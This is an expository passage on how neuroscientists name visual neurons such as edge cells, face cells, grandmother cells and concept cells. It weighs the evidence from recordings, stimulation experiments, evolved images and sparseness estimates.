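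The Gabor model suggests that edge cells will give false alarms. Physiologists would call a model cell with a frequency range of 1.4 octaves and a phase of 90 degrees an edge cell. Yet a full-contrast edge in the best position produces only 76% of the cell's response to the best grating of the same contrast. That grating at 76% of the edge's contrast therefore excites the cell as much as the edge does, as long as its stripes line up with the filter. Outdoors, a patch of parallel grass stems could excite the cell as much as the outline of a rock.

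The neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen made a similar point in his part of the 2005 review. He wrote that despite much effort, computer vision researchers had found it impossible to detect even the simple outline of an object with a filter like a simple or complex cell. He also doubted that a map of edges would be useful to the brain. One of the brain's hardest tasks is working out the three-dimensional surfaces in a scene from a flat image, and V1 probably contributes to this in ways that its response to edges does not reveal.

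A population of cells could still detect edges even if a single filter cannot. Later stages could combine many filters of different angles, widths and positions, much as they could combine cells to measure an angle. The population would then detect the edge, and each cell would only contribute evidence. The natural-image experiments support the name "orientation-selective cell", which doesn't imply that the cell ignores texture or that the brain interprets its spikes as edges. None of the studies changed the firing of V1 cells to test the effect on an animal's behavior.

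### How much of V1 was unexplained?

In 2005, Olshausen and David Field argued in *How close are we to understanding V1?* that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. Their figure combines two estimates, which Olshausen summarised in the review by Carandini and colleagues. The first concerns which cells physiologists record from. An experimenter moving an electrode through the cortex finds cells by their spikes, and so tends to find the ones that fire most. Calculations of the brain's energy use suggest that cells in the primate cortex fire less than once per second on average, but many studies report background rates well above this. Olshausen and Field estimated that experimenters may have missed up to 60% of V1 cells for this reason.

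The second estimate is that models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the cells that experimenters found. If models explain 40% of the behaviour of 40% of the cells, they explain 16% overall, leaving about 85% unexplained. This calculation assumes that the models explain nothing about the missed cells. If the models worked equally well for those cells, the explained share would be 40%, so more than a quarter of the 85% depends on cells that nobody had examined.

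The bias is real, however, and it also affects the evidence from natural images. The cat study excluded any cell that averaged less than one spike per second, and the remaining cells had a median rate of six spikes per second. Excluding quiet cells is practical, since they give the experimenter few spikes to average. But a quiet cell might fire only at a particular arrangement of contours, in which case the usual procedure would remove the cells least likely to fit the names "bar" and "edge".

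Olshausen was also concerned about how the models fail. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing during a film and mainly gets the size of the bursts wrong. In V1, the models miss some bursts and predict others that do not occur. He concluded that small adjustments would not be enough, and that researchers should use natural scenes to discover how the cells work as well as to test existing ideas. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, also argued for natural stimuli. They pointed out that most notions of sensory processing at the time came from experiments with simple sets of stimuli, and that a growing number of researchers doubted that this approach was enough by itself.

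Rust and Movshon replied that the models that did badly on natural scenes were out of date. The "old standard model" has one filter for a simple cell and two for a complex cell. By 2005, physiologists knew that many cells need more filters. They also knew that a cell adjusts its sensitivity to the brightness, contrast and timing of the stimulus, that it adapts to what it has recently responded to, and that patterns outside its receptive field can suppress it. They had discovered all of these mechanisms with artificial stimuli, and we should expect a model without them to fail on a natural film, which engages most of them at once.

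Rust and Movshon also stated that nobody had found a response to a natural scene that the updated model could not explain. But they acknowledged that no method existed for fitting all the parts of the model to a single cell. Without such a fit, nobody could calculate what the model predicts for a given cell and photograph, so no natural scene could have contradicted it.

The finding that natural phases make complex cells more sensitive is a good test of the two positions. It favours Felsen and Dan because it came from an experiment with photographs and existing models of complex cells did not predict it. But to show that phase was the cause, the team also needed random patterns matched to each photograph and images with only one natural property at a time. These are carefully designed artificial stimuli of the kind Rust and Movshon recommend.

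As a precedent for using simple stimuli, Carandini and colleagues cite Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out how nerve cells produce spikes by holding a cell's voltage at fixed levels. They would probably not have found their equations by imitating the irregular signals a cell normally receives. But some of the disagreement is about which brain area is under study. Carandini and colleagues also warn that simple stimuli could be hopeless for areas beyond V1, where cells probably analyse scenes in more specialised ways. A model based on orientation and spatial frequency predicted only about 10% of the explainable variance in V4. Rust and Movshon accept natural images as a starting point in such areas, but object to using them as the main tool in V1, where they think exploration is over and researchers should be testing hypotheses.

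Later modelling work supports part of their case. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a model of human vision that performed well on average across a large database of natural images but misrepresented masking, a basic effect in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Tests with artificial stimuli revealed the error, and the corrected model still did well on the natural images.

### Searching beyond bars and edges

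Researchers have since tested far more complicated stimuli. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) takes it as established that V1 cells have far more complex preferences than their responses to gratings or Gabor patches suggest.

One source of this view is a 2018 study by Shiming Tang and colleagues, who used a microscope and a fluorescent indicator to record from large numbers of cells in the upper layers of V1 in awake macaques. They showed the animals thousands of patterns, including corners, curves and crossings as well as bars and edges. Many of the cells responded much more strongly to one of the complex patterns than to any bar or edge. Hubel and Wiesel's hypercomplex cells, which respond less when a line is too long, were an early hint of such preferences. A microscope also shows cells that an electrode might miss because they seldom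 fire, which reduces the sampling bias that worried Olshausen and Field.

For many of these cells, "bar cell" would not even describe the preferred stimulus, because a corner excited them more than a bar, the best of the simple patterns. Orientation still matters, since a corner that points the wrong way excites them less. Tang's patterns were also artificial, so his results support testing a wider range of stimuli, but not necessarily natural ones.

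Edgar Walker and colleagues went further in 2019 by using a neural network to generate the stimuli, as Höfling and colleagues later did for the mouse retina. Walker's team trained the network on the responses of thousands of cells in mouse V1 to natural images, then showed the images it generated to the same mice. These images excited the cells more than the control stimuli did. Many contained complex shapes that are common in natural scenes but look quite unlike a Gabor function.

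In the mouse, then, neither a bar nor an edge is a reliable guess at what excites a V1 cell most. This may not apply to cats and monkeys, whose vision is much sharper. An optimised image also shows only what excites a cell most. It doesn't show which features lower the firing rate, and these matter for the steadily firing monkey cells that Karantzas and colleagues described. It also doesn't show how many other images would excite the cell nearly as much. An optimised image can therefore correct the name of a cell's preferred stimulus, but it doesn't show that the cell is a detector of that stimulus.

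## Hand cells and face cells in the monkey temporal lobe

If some cells in V1 respond best to corners and curves, cells further along the visual pathway might respond best to whole objects. Charles Gross and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found early evidence of this in the late 1960s, when they recorded from the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region along the lower side of the brain. Damage there impairs a monkey's ability to tell objects apart by sight. Gross (2002) recalled in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* that most visual physiologists at the time had never heard of the area.

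### A hand in front of the screen

One cell did not respond to any of the light patterns that Gross's team projected. Then an experimenter waved a hand in front of the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. The team spent the next 12 hours testing the cell with shapes cut from paper. They ranked the shapes by how strongly the cell responded, but found no simple physical property that explained the order. The stronger the response, the more the shape looked to the team like the shadow of a monkey's hand.

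The team reported this cell in 1969 and described its discovery more fully in 1972. The name "hand cell" depends on the experimenters' sense of what looks like a hand, which is harder to check than the angle of a bar. Gross also thought his team had probably been primed to notice such cells. They knew that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had predicted them, and they worked at the same institute as Lettvin and across the river from Hubel and Wiesel at Harvard. Physiologists who expect to find a hand cell are more likely to test paper cutouts of hands than of other shapes, such as leaves.

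Gross's team also reported cells that fired selectively to faces. Other laboratories began to replicate and extend these findings about ten years later. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, a review of evidence from single cells, lists the stimuli that early researchers used as controls. The face cells barely responded to textures, brushes, gratings, bars, edges, food, or models of snakes and spiders, but they did respond to real faces and plastic models of faces. This rules out the possibility that the cells respond to anything complicated or alarming, but controls such as brushes look too little like faces to be a strict test of selectivity.

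Physiologists found little good evidence for cells selective for other things that matter to monkeys, such as fruit or tree branches. Gross suggested that faces require more cells because they look very similar and a monkey must tell them apart, whereas it rarely needs to tell one banana from another. He also noted that even the most selective face cells usually fire, if more weakly, in response to a variety of individual faces.

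### Reducing an object to its critical feature

In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese physiologist Keiji Tanaka developed a more systematic way to find out what excites a temporal-lobe cell. He and his colleagues showed an anaesthetised monkey dozens of objects, including imitation animals and plants, and picked the one that excited the cell most. They then replaced the object with a flat picture and simplified it step by step, leaving out a colour, texture or part if the cell still responded fully without it. They stopped when any further simplification weakened the response, and called the remaining pattern the cell's critical feature. For one cell, they reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a short bar projecting from below.

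After the first round of tests, it would have been natural to call this cell a "bottle cell". The reduction shows that this name is too narrow, because many things that are not bottles contain an ellipse and a bar. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) reports that most cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no relation in meaning. One cell, for example, might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A shared critical feature could explain these responses.

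Reduction can miss other patterns that excite the same cell. For example, a cell might fire fully at either a ball on a stem or a dark stripe, and a toy might have both. If the experimenter erases the stripe first, the cell keeps firing, and the ball on a stem is identified as the critical feature. Erasing the ball and stem first would identify the stripe instead. Either pattern is enough to excite the cell, so reduction finds only one of the "or" terms in Barlow's rule. It is also poorly suited to finding the "and not" terms, because the experimenter only removes parts from an object that already excites the cell, and never adds things that might silence the cell.

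The responses of some face cells cannot be reduced to a simple pattern. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, found cells that detect distinct combinations of face parts. The cells were also tuned to the geometry of facial features. Most often this tuning was ramp-shaped, meaning that firing kept rising from one end of the tested range to the other, so the cell's preferred stimulus was the most extreme face the experimenter drew. In a face-selective region further back in the brain, however, recordings published in 2012 showed that an eye-like shape in one part of the receptive field accounted for the first spikes of most cells, so "eye cell" might be a better name for those.

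### Electrodes guided by brain scans

Early electrode surveys found face-selective cells in scattered clusters, and they never made up more than 20 to 30% of the cells in any region. However, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, showed patches of cortex in both humans and macaques that were more active when the subject looked at faces. Each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of cells, so a patch could still contain a mixture of cells that respond best to different stimuli.

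Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and their colleagues resolved this in 2006 by using fMRI to decide where to put the electrode. They scanned two macaques, located the middle face patch, which covers about 16 square millimetres, and recorded from 405 cells there. The monkeys saw 96 images, of which 16 were faces and the rest were bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. About 80% of the cells responded to at least one image. The team measured each cell's preference with the index

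(*F* − *O*) / (*F* + *O*),

where *F* is the cell's average response to faces and *O* is its average response to other objects. By the usual criterion, a cell is face-selective if one response is at least twice the other, which gives an index of at least one third in either direction. Of the 310 responsive cells in this count, 302 met the criterion, or 97%. This much-quoted figure includes 22 cells that faces inhibited. The share of cells that faces excited selectively was 90%.

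The preference was also strong. The average size of the index was 0.90 in one monkey and 0.87 in the other, meaning responses were 19 and 14 times as large for faces as for other objects. Some cells had not responded to any of these images. The team tested 14 of them with more images, and nine responded to profiles, other expressions or monkey faces. Faces therefore excite most cells in this patch much more than other ordinary objects do, which is the first claim in the label "face cell".

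The evidence for specificity is less complete. The only non-face images that clearly excited the population were round, including a clock and an apple, so the cells respond somewhat to shapes that share an outline with a face. The 14-to-1 ratio also comes from a test set in which one in six images was a face. If only one in 50 things a monkey looks at is a face, and the other 49 affect the cell as much as the average object in the test, faces would account for 14 / (14 + 49), or 22%, of the spikes added to the cell's resting rate.

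Newer probes, which record many cells at once, also find more cells with weak preferences. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used such probes and measured selectivity with *d*′, which divides the difference between the average responses to faces and objects by how much responses vary within each group. Only 54.5% of 310 cells in the middle patch reached a *d*′ of 0.2. This threshold is lenient, because if both sets of responses follow bell curves of equal width, a cell with this score responds more to a random face than to a random object only 56% of the time. The percentage of cells is not directly comparable with the 97%, which came from a ratio of averages that ignores variation between images. The probes may also have picked up cells at the edge of the patch. Still, "a region of face cells" seems too simple a description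 of the middle patch.

Tsao and Freiwald's team also tested what information a group of face cells could provide to the rest of the brain. From the firing pattern of 94 cells, they could always determine that a face was a face, and 74% of the time they could identify which of the 96 images it was. Accuracy was highest at 133 milliseconds for the category and at 192 milliseconds for the individual.

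### Stimulating and silencing face cells

The evidence that the brain uses the activity of face cells is better than the equivalent evidence for most of the cells labeled earlier, because experiments have changed the firing of face cells and measured the effect on behavior. In 2006, Seyed-Reza Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky trained monkeys to decide whether an image hidden in visual noise was a face. Applying a weak current among face-selective cells made the monkeys choose "face" more often, and the effect was larger where the cells were more selective. In 2015, Afraz, Edward Boyden and James DiCarlo made cells sensitive to light, then used light to silence small clusters of them while monkeys judged whether faces were male or female. Silencing face-selective clusters made the monkeys slightly worse at the task.

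Shi and colleagues cite another experiment, in which stimulating face patches distorted the perception of faces but not of other objects. The comparison with other objects is important because a current that disturbed vision in general would also impair judgements about faces.

These experiments all affected groups of neighbouring cells, so they show that the brain uses face patches, but not that it treats a spike from any one cell as a sign of a face. The tasks also place different demands on the cells, because noticing a face depends on what all faces have in common, while judging its sex depends on how faces differ. Tsao and Livingstone (2008) call these opposing demands in *Mechanisms of Face Perception*, but the name "face cell" does not distinguish between them.

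### Face cells during films and free viewing

In a typical recording experiment, a monkey stares at a dot while isolated pictures appear on a blank screen. McMahon, Russ and colleagues (2015), in *Single-Unit Activity during Natural Vision*, also let macaques watch natural films and recorded from a face patch called AF. Neighbouring cells in this patch responded largely independently. If each cell had simply fired when a face was in view, their responses should have risen and fallen together.

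David Leopold, that study's senior author, and his colleagues later recorded from 389 cells in four face patches while macaques watched videos. They also scanned monkeys' brains with fMRI and grouped the cells by which brain regions were active at the same moments as each cell. Cells in different patches often fell into the same group, while cells at the same recording site fell into different groups. Two neighbouring cells may therefore both count as face cells when tested with flashed pictures, yet respond to different events in a film. The recordings do not establish what those events are. In a film, a face appears together with movement, a body and often another animal's gaze, which is the problem with natural stimuli that Rust and Movshon described.

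Free eye movements do not by themselves remove the preference for faces. Livingstone, Gabriel Kreiman and their colleagues compared cells' responses just after a picture appeared with those after the monkey had moved its eyes to a new part of it. Across 6,312 cells, the face indices in the two conditions correlated at 0.63, and only 39 of 2,683 face cells differed significantly between them. The label "face cell" is therefore reasonably accurate when monkeys explore photographs for themselves, although it describes little of what the cells do from moment to moment in a film.

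*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes recordings from two face-selective regions in two macaques that viewed complex photographs. The cells responded to faces, and also to places where a body indicated that a face ought to be, even if something else was there. These extra responses are errors by a strict test of specificity, but they make sense for an animal that often sees faces partly hidden, because a body usually means that a face is nearby. Tests that show isolated objects on blank screens exclude the body's influence, which may explain why earlier studies found that face cells did not respond to bodies.

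*The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025) reports responses to objects that merely look like faces, recorded with electrodes inside the human brain. Most sites that responded selectively to these objects also responded selectively to faces, but the responses to the objects were much smaller. The electrodes record from populations of neurons, so the result does not show how single cells behave.

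Cells outside the temporal face patches can also respond most strongly to faces. *An implanted lennula approach to measure neural Ca2+ responses* (2026) describes imaging cells in V3 and MT, two areas earlier in the visual pathway, while marmosets watched natural films. The cells often responded most to sections that contained faces. Nobody calls them face cells, and attention or emotion may have contributed to the effect, so a high response to faces in a film is weak evidence for the label by itself.

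### Images evolved to excite a cell

Photographs and films still contain only what someone chose to show. In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues partly overcame this limit by using a temporal-lobe cell's own firing to guide the search for images that excite it, much as other researchers did with model neurons in earlier visual areas. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes the method. A neural network generates a set of images from lists of numbers, and the monkey sees them while the experimenter counts the cell's spikes. A program keeps the lists that produced the most effective images, mixes them and adds small random changes to produce the next set. After many rounds, the images excite the cell strongly. Some of the images that Ponce's group evolved looked like animals or familiar people, but others matched no recognisable category.

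In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) evolved images that strongly excited face cells and asked people to judge them. People saw the images as clearly different from real faces, though slightly more face-like than other objects. The researchers concluded that the cells respond to visual features that faces contain rather than to the idea of a face. A Harvard summary of the study, *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, warns against relying on "word models" of such cells.

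This weakens the strong version of the first claim, that faces excite the cell more than anything else could, but it does less damage to the idea that the cell helps to find faces. A smoke alarm that responded most to a chemical never found in fires could still be useful for detecting fires. If firing keeps rising as a feature becomes more extreme, as in the ramp-shaped tuning that Freiwald and colleagues found, a search for the highest response will go past any real face towards a caricature. The monkeys also did not report what they saw, so nobody knows whether the evolved images looked like faces to them.

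### A category detector or a general shape code

Two explanations can account for most of these results. On one of them, the brain first decides whether something is a face, and only faces go on to a specialised analysis. On the other, face cells measure the same shape features in every object, and faces happen to score high. In 2020 Bao, She and colleagues developed the second idea into a map of the inferior temporal cortex. They used an artificial neural network trained to classify objects and reduced its activity to a few dimensions, so that every object became a point in an "object space". A cell's response depends on how far the object lies along one direction in this space, called the cell's axis:

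*r* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *f* is the object's value on one feature and each *c* is the weight the cell gives to that feature. Face patches correspond to one region of the map, alongside patches for other kinds of object.

A cell can look like a face detector without any rule about faces. Suppose, as a toy example, that a cell gives a weight of 2 to roundness and 1 to dark spots on a light surface, with all values relative to the average object.

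| Object | Roundness | Dark spots | Response relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Clock | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Apple | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Chair | −2 | −1 | −5 |

The face ranks first, and the order of the other objects is also meaningful because the same two weights produce it. If the cell is instead a strict detector that applies a yes-or-no test to its input, its small responses to clocks and chairs should contain no useful information about faces.

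Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, tested this by showing macaques hundreds of objects. Cells in and around the face patches responded to the objects in a graded way, and these responses predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain the relationship. The responses to objects also contained information about a cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not provide, which researchers had missed by testing face cells almost exclusively with faces. These findings are strong evidence against the idea that face cells are strict face detectors.

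If the axis explanation is right, a cell that prefers round objects should also prefer round faces. In the toy example, a rounder face with values of 3.4 and 2.8 should produce a response of 9.6, and a longer face with values of 2.6 and 3.2 should produce 8.4. Shi and colleagues tested this prediction with 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, each shown for 150 milliseconds. For each cell in the middle patch, they calculated one axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces, using a 60-dimensional space.

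The two axes did not match. In the two main dimensions, the object axes mostly pointed towards faces, while the face axes pointed in many directions. The face axis could not explain any of the variation in responses to objects, and the object axis could not explain any of the variation in responses to faces. The team then repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes were aligned, as the general shape code predicts. At about 100 milliseconds the face axis changed, but the object axis stayed the same throughout. In 62% of cells the face axis clearly reversed in the two main dimensions, so the cell in the toy example would first fire more for the round face and a moment later more for the long one.

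Both explanations therefore seem partly right, but at different times in the response. The early response fits what Vinken and colleagues found, and the later one depends on the image being a face. When the team reconstructed faces from the activity of many cells, the later responses identified individuals better than the early ones. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other, so the same number of spikes from a cell can mean different things at 90 and 130 milliseconds.

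It is unlikely that each cell follows a single complicated rule that only looks like two different axes when researchers fit straight lines to faces and objects separately, because a fixed rule would not reverse within 20 milliseconds. Shi and colleagues also checked units in an artificial network that have a single axis by design. The face and object axes of these units were correlated, unlike those of the real cells.

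The controls in the same study are the clearest evidence against treating a cell's firing rate as a sign of a face. Pictures of animal bodies without faces excited the cells more, on average, than some faces did, but only the faces triggered the switch. Some degraded faces also triggered it, although they excited the cells only weakly. The switch across the population was therefore a better sign of a face than the firing rate was. This makes the claim of specificity weak for single cells and much stronger for the patch. Even the patch's specificity is not all-or-none, since dog faces had variable effects and face-like objects had weak ones.

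The switch may not be unique to faces. Many cells outside the face patches also changed their axes for the objects they preferred, though less consistently. The face patches may therefore be the best-studied example of a general property of the inferior temporal cortex. Tsao, who took part in the 2006 recordings, the 2020 map and the 2026 study, said in Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* that she had believed in fixed tuning and still found the result a little hard to accept. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay said that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning in which a cell has one fixed response to a stimulus.

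Shi's team recorded from three monkeys as they passively viewed isolated grey pictures, so it remains unclear whether the switch happens when a face turns or moves through a crowded scene. The recordings also don't show whether a monkey sees a face when the switch occurs. The team plans to show partial faces and face-like objects to subjects who report what they see.

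## Grandmother cells and the human "concept cells"

A grandmother cell would fire for only one person, while even the most selective face cells in monkeys usually fire for several. Jerome Lettvin, who had led the frog experiments, invented the name for a joke about a hypothesis, whereas "bug detector" and "face cell" came from recordings. Decades later, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues found human cells that respond to very different pictures of the same celebrity and named them concept cells. Scientists still disagree about whether these are the grandmother cells Lettvin described.

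### Lettvin's joke and Konorski's theory

Lettvin told his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a story about a Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she appears from behind, upside down or in a caricature. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is but has lost all idea of his own mother. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

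The abstract of *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* dates the story to 1967, while the main text gives "around 1969". The later date is much more likely, because Roth's novel came out in 1969 and Lettvin introduces Portnoy as already world-famous for his complaint. Gross also writes that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed the same idea a few years before Lettvin, and Konorski's book did not appear until 1967.

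Anyone who took the story literally would accept all three claims that a label implies: mothers excite the cells, nothing else does, and Portnoy's brain needs the cells to know his mother. The surgeon tests the third claim by removing them. The story is less clear about what the cells stand for. They respond to "a mother", but when they are removed Portnoy loses only his knowledge of his own mother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that later writers also tended to blur the difference between a cell for *my* grandmother and a cell for *any* grandmother.

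Konorski meant the idea seriously, and Lettvin did not know of his work. Konorski began with Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex as a hierarchy in which cells at each stage respond to more specific patterns. He argued that people and animals notice faces and objects rather than lines and corners, so the hierarchy should continue until single cells stand for whole perceptions. He named these cells "gnostic units", from the Greek word for knowledge.

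Konorski also drew on the effects of brain damage. Patients with agnosia can see but cannot recognise what they see, and the problem may be worse for one class of things, such as faces, than for others. He therefore grouped his units into "gnostic fields", including separate fields for faces, animate objects, small objects that one can handle, voices and spatial relations. Destroying a field should cause agnosia for the class of things it represents.

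In 1974 Konorski took the hand and face cells that Gross's team had found in monkeys as confirmation of his theory. The cells support his idea of fields better than his idea of units. Researchers found areas rich in face cells, and Gross considers Konorski's map of the fields remarkably close to later findings. But a cell that fires for many faces does not represent a single perception in the way Konorski proposed.

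### Barlow's cardinal cells

The idea of a single cell at the top of the brain's hierarchy is older than either proposal. In 1890 the American psychologist William James imagined a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in 1940 and described the mind as "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell".

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow took a position between the two and summarised it in five "dogmas". The first is that scientists should study how individual cells interact to understand the nervous system. The second is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow also proposed that experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature to patterns that recur in the input, and he kept his 1969 idea that faster firing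 signals greater certainty.

In the remaining dogma, Barlow proposed that a perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. He called them "cardinal" cells, because a church has more cardinals than popes. He thought grandmother cells were inadequate because a single cell cannot represent everything someone notices about a person at a given moment.

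Suppose someone knows 100 people and sees them in 20 places, doing any of 10 things. The brain would need 20,000 cells to have one for each possible scene, but only 130 to have one for each person, place and activity, with three firing at a time. One of the 130 would still be a cell for grandmother, but representing grandmother knitting at the bus stop would also require the cells for knitting and the bus stop.

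Under Barlow's doctrine, a cell can thus have a fairly specific name, but each perception requires several cells. Hubel and Wiesel were less sure. In a passage that Barwich quotes, they doubted that a cell for one's grandmother exists but admitted that they had no good alternative.

### Seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported recordings from eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes for 7 to 10 days to find where the seizures began, choosing the positions only for medical reasons. Fine wires at the tip of each electrode picked up the spikes of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

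The team usually began with a screening session in the morning. They showed the patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which they had chosen after asking about the patient's interests. They quickly analysed the results to find pictures that had excited at least one cell. Later that day they ran a testing session, in which they showed three to eight pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. A typical testing session had about 89 pictures, including views of 14 such people or things. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face.

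The team recorded 993 signals in the testing sessions, 343 from single neurons and 650 that mixed spikes from several neighbouring neurons. A signal counted as responding to a picture if its typical number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the background average by more than five standard deviations. By this strict test, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and 51 of them responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing. For most of the 51, that thing was a person, but for six it was a landmark, for five an animal and for two a food.

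The best-known of these cells was in one patient's left hippocampus. It responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, firing an average of about five spikes between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after each photograph appeared. It was otherwise almost silent and did not respond significantly to any of the pictures of other people or things.

The team measured consistency by calculating how well a cell's response separated pictures of one person from all the others. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of the person draws more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of something else, with ties counting as half. The Aniston cell scored 1.00, the maximum. The median for the 51 signals was 0.94, which means that about five of the 80 other pictures in the set would, on average, draw more spikes than a picture of the preferred person.

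The perfect score also depends on how the team classified photographs of Aniston with her then husband, the actor Brad Pitt. The cell did not respond to these, and the team counted them as pictures of something else. If the label means that the cell signals Aniston's presence, each failure to respond is a miss. Outside the laboratory, a person usually appears with other people and objects, so this exception may matter more than the cell's responses to seven portraits.

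A cell in another patient's right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, whom she had recently played in a film. It did not respond to other pictures of Catwoman. A face and a line of text share almost no shapes, so the kind of visual feature that might explain a face cell can't explain these responses. In the 2005 experiment, however, only eight of the 132 responsive signals were selective for both a person or thing and its written name.

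A third patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. One signal, a mixture from several neurons, responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". The two buildings look somewhat alike, which might explain why the signal responded to both, but not why it responded to the words. The signal seems to have depended on what the patient believed the pictures showed.

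Later experiments showed that spoken names could also excite concept cells. In 2009, Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a hippocampal cell that responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, to her written name and to her name spoken by a synthesised voice. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that these cells carry little information about the sensory details of a stimulus, and that the neocortex supplies those details when someone fully remembers a person.

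### Aniston's co-star and the problem of related people

The day after the team found the Aniston cell, they showed the patient many more pictures related to Aniston. The cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch described this cell and others like it in their Scientific American article *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*. One cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*, another to two basketball players, and another to Quian Quiroga and other scientists who had worked with the patient. The Winfrey cell also responded, though more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

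The three scientists conclude that when a concept cell responds to more than one concept, the concepts tend to be closely related. They propose that the brain stores associations through this overlap. If some of the cells that fire for a friend also begin to fire for the café where one met him, thinking of either can bring the other to mind.

Their examples fit this proposal, but the choice of pictures could partly explain them. If experimenters follow up a response to Aniston with pictures of her colleagues, they are more likely to find a second response to a colleague than to something unrelated, such as a lighthouse. A fair test needs as many chances to find a second response to something unrelated as to something related.

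The name can also become impossible to test if it changes with each new result. One could call the Aniston cell a detector of the blonde women in *Friends*, and the Skywalker cell a Jedi detector. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch recognise this difficulty and say that such broad definitions make it a semantic question whether these are grandmother cells. A broader label would be more useful if experimenters used it to predict the cell's response to a picture they had not yet shown, for example that the Skywalker cell will respond to a third Jedi but not to Darth Vader.

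### How many things excite one cell?

A cell that responds to one person out of 100 may still respond to many others whom the experimenters did not show. Suppose that a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and that a cell responds to 0.5% of them, which is 50. If the experimenters show 100 of the 10,000 at random, the chance of exactly *k* responses is approximately

*P*(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.005<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.995<sup>100−*k*</sup>,

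where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures from 100. The table shows what this means for 1,000 cells, each of which responds to 50 things.

| Responses in a set of 100 | Cells out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 606 |
| Exactly one | 304 |
| Two | 76 |
| Three or more | 14 |

Of the 394 cells that respond to anything in the test set, 304 respond to exactly one thing in it. An experimenter would therefore see 77% of the responsive cells behave like perfect grandmother cells, although each of them also responds to 49 things outside the set. The set is unlikely to include the co-star who would reveal the error, since any particular person has only a 1% chance of being in it.

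More pictures would help, but the patient's time limits how many a team can show. The experimenters would need to show about 600 more to have a 95% chance of finding a second effective stimulus for one of these cells. In the 2005 sessions, showing 89 pictures six times each took about half an hour. At that pace, 600 pictures would take nearly three and a half hours, and by then the electrode might be recording from different neurons.

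Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things really excite these cells. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of stimuli to which a neuron responds. A strict grandmother cell would have *a* = 1/*U*, where *U* is the number of things the person knows. If every value of *a* is equally plausible at first, then after a cell has responded to *r* of *S* pictures, the probability density of *a* is

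*f*(*a*) = (*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *r*) × *a<sup>r</sup>* × (1 − *a*)<sup>*S*−*r*</sup>.

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1%. But values up to about 4.6% remain plausible at the 95% level, so a cell that seems to respond to only one thing could respond to about 460 out of 10,000. To narrow the range, Waydo and colleagues also included the cells that responded to nothing. They used 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients.

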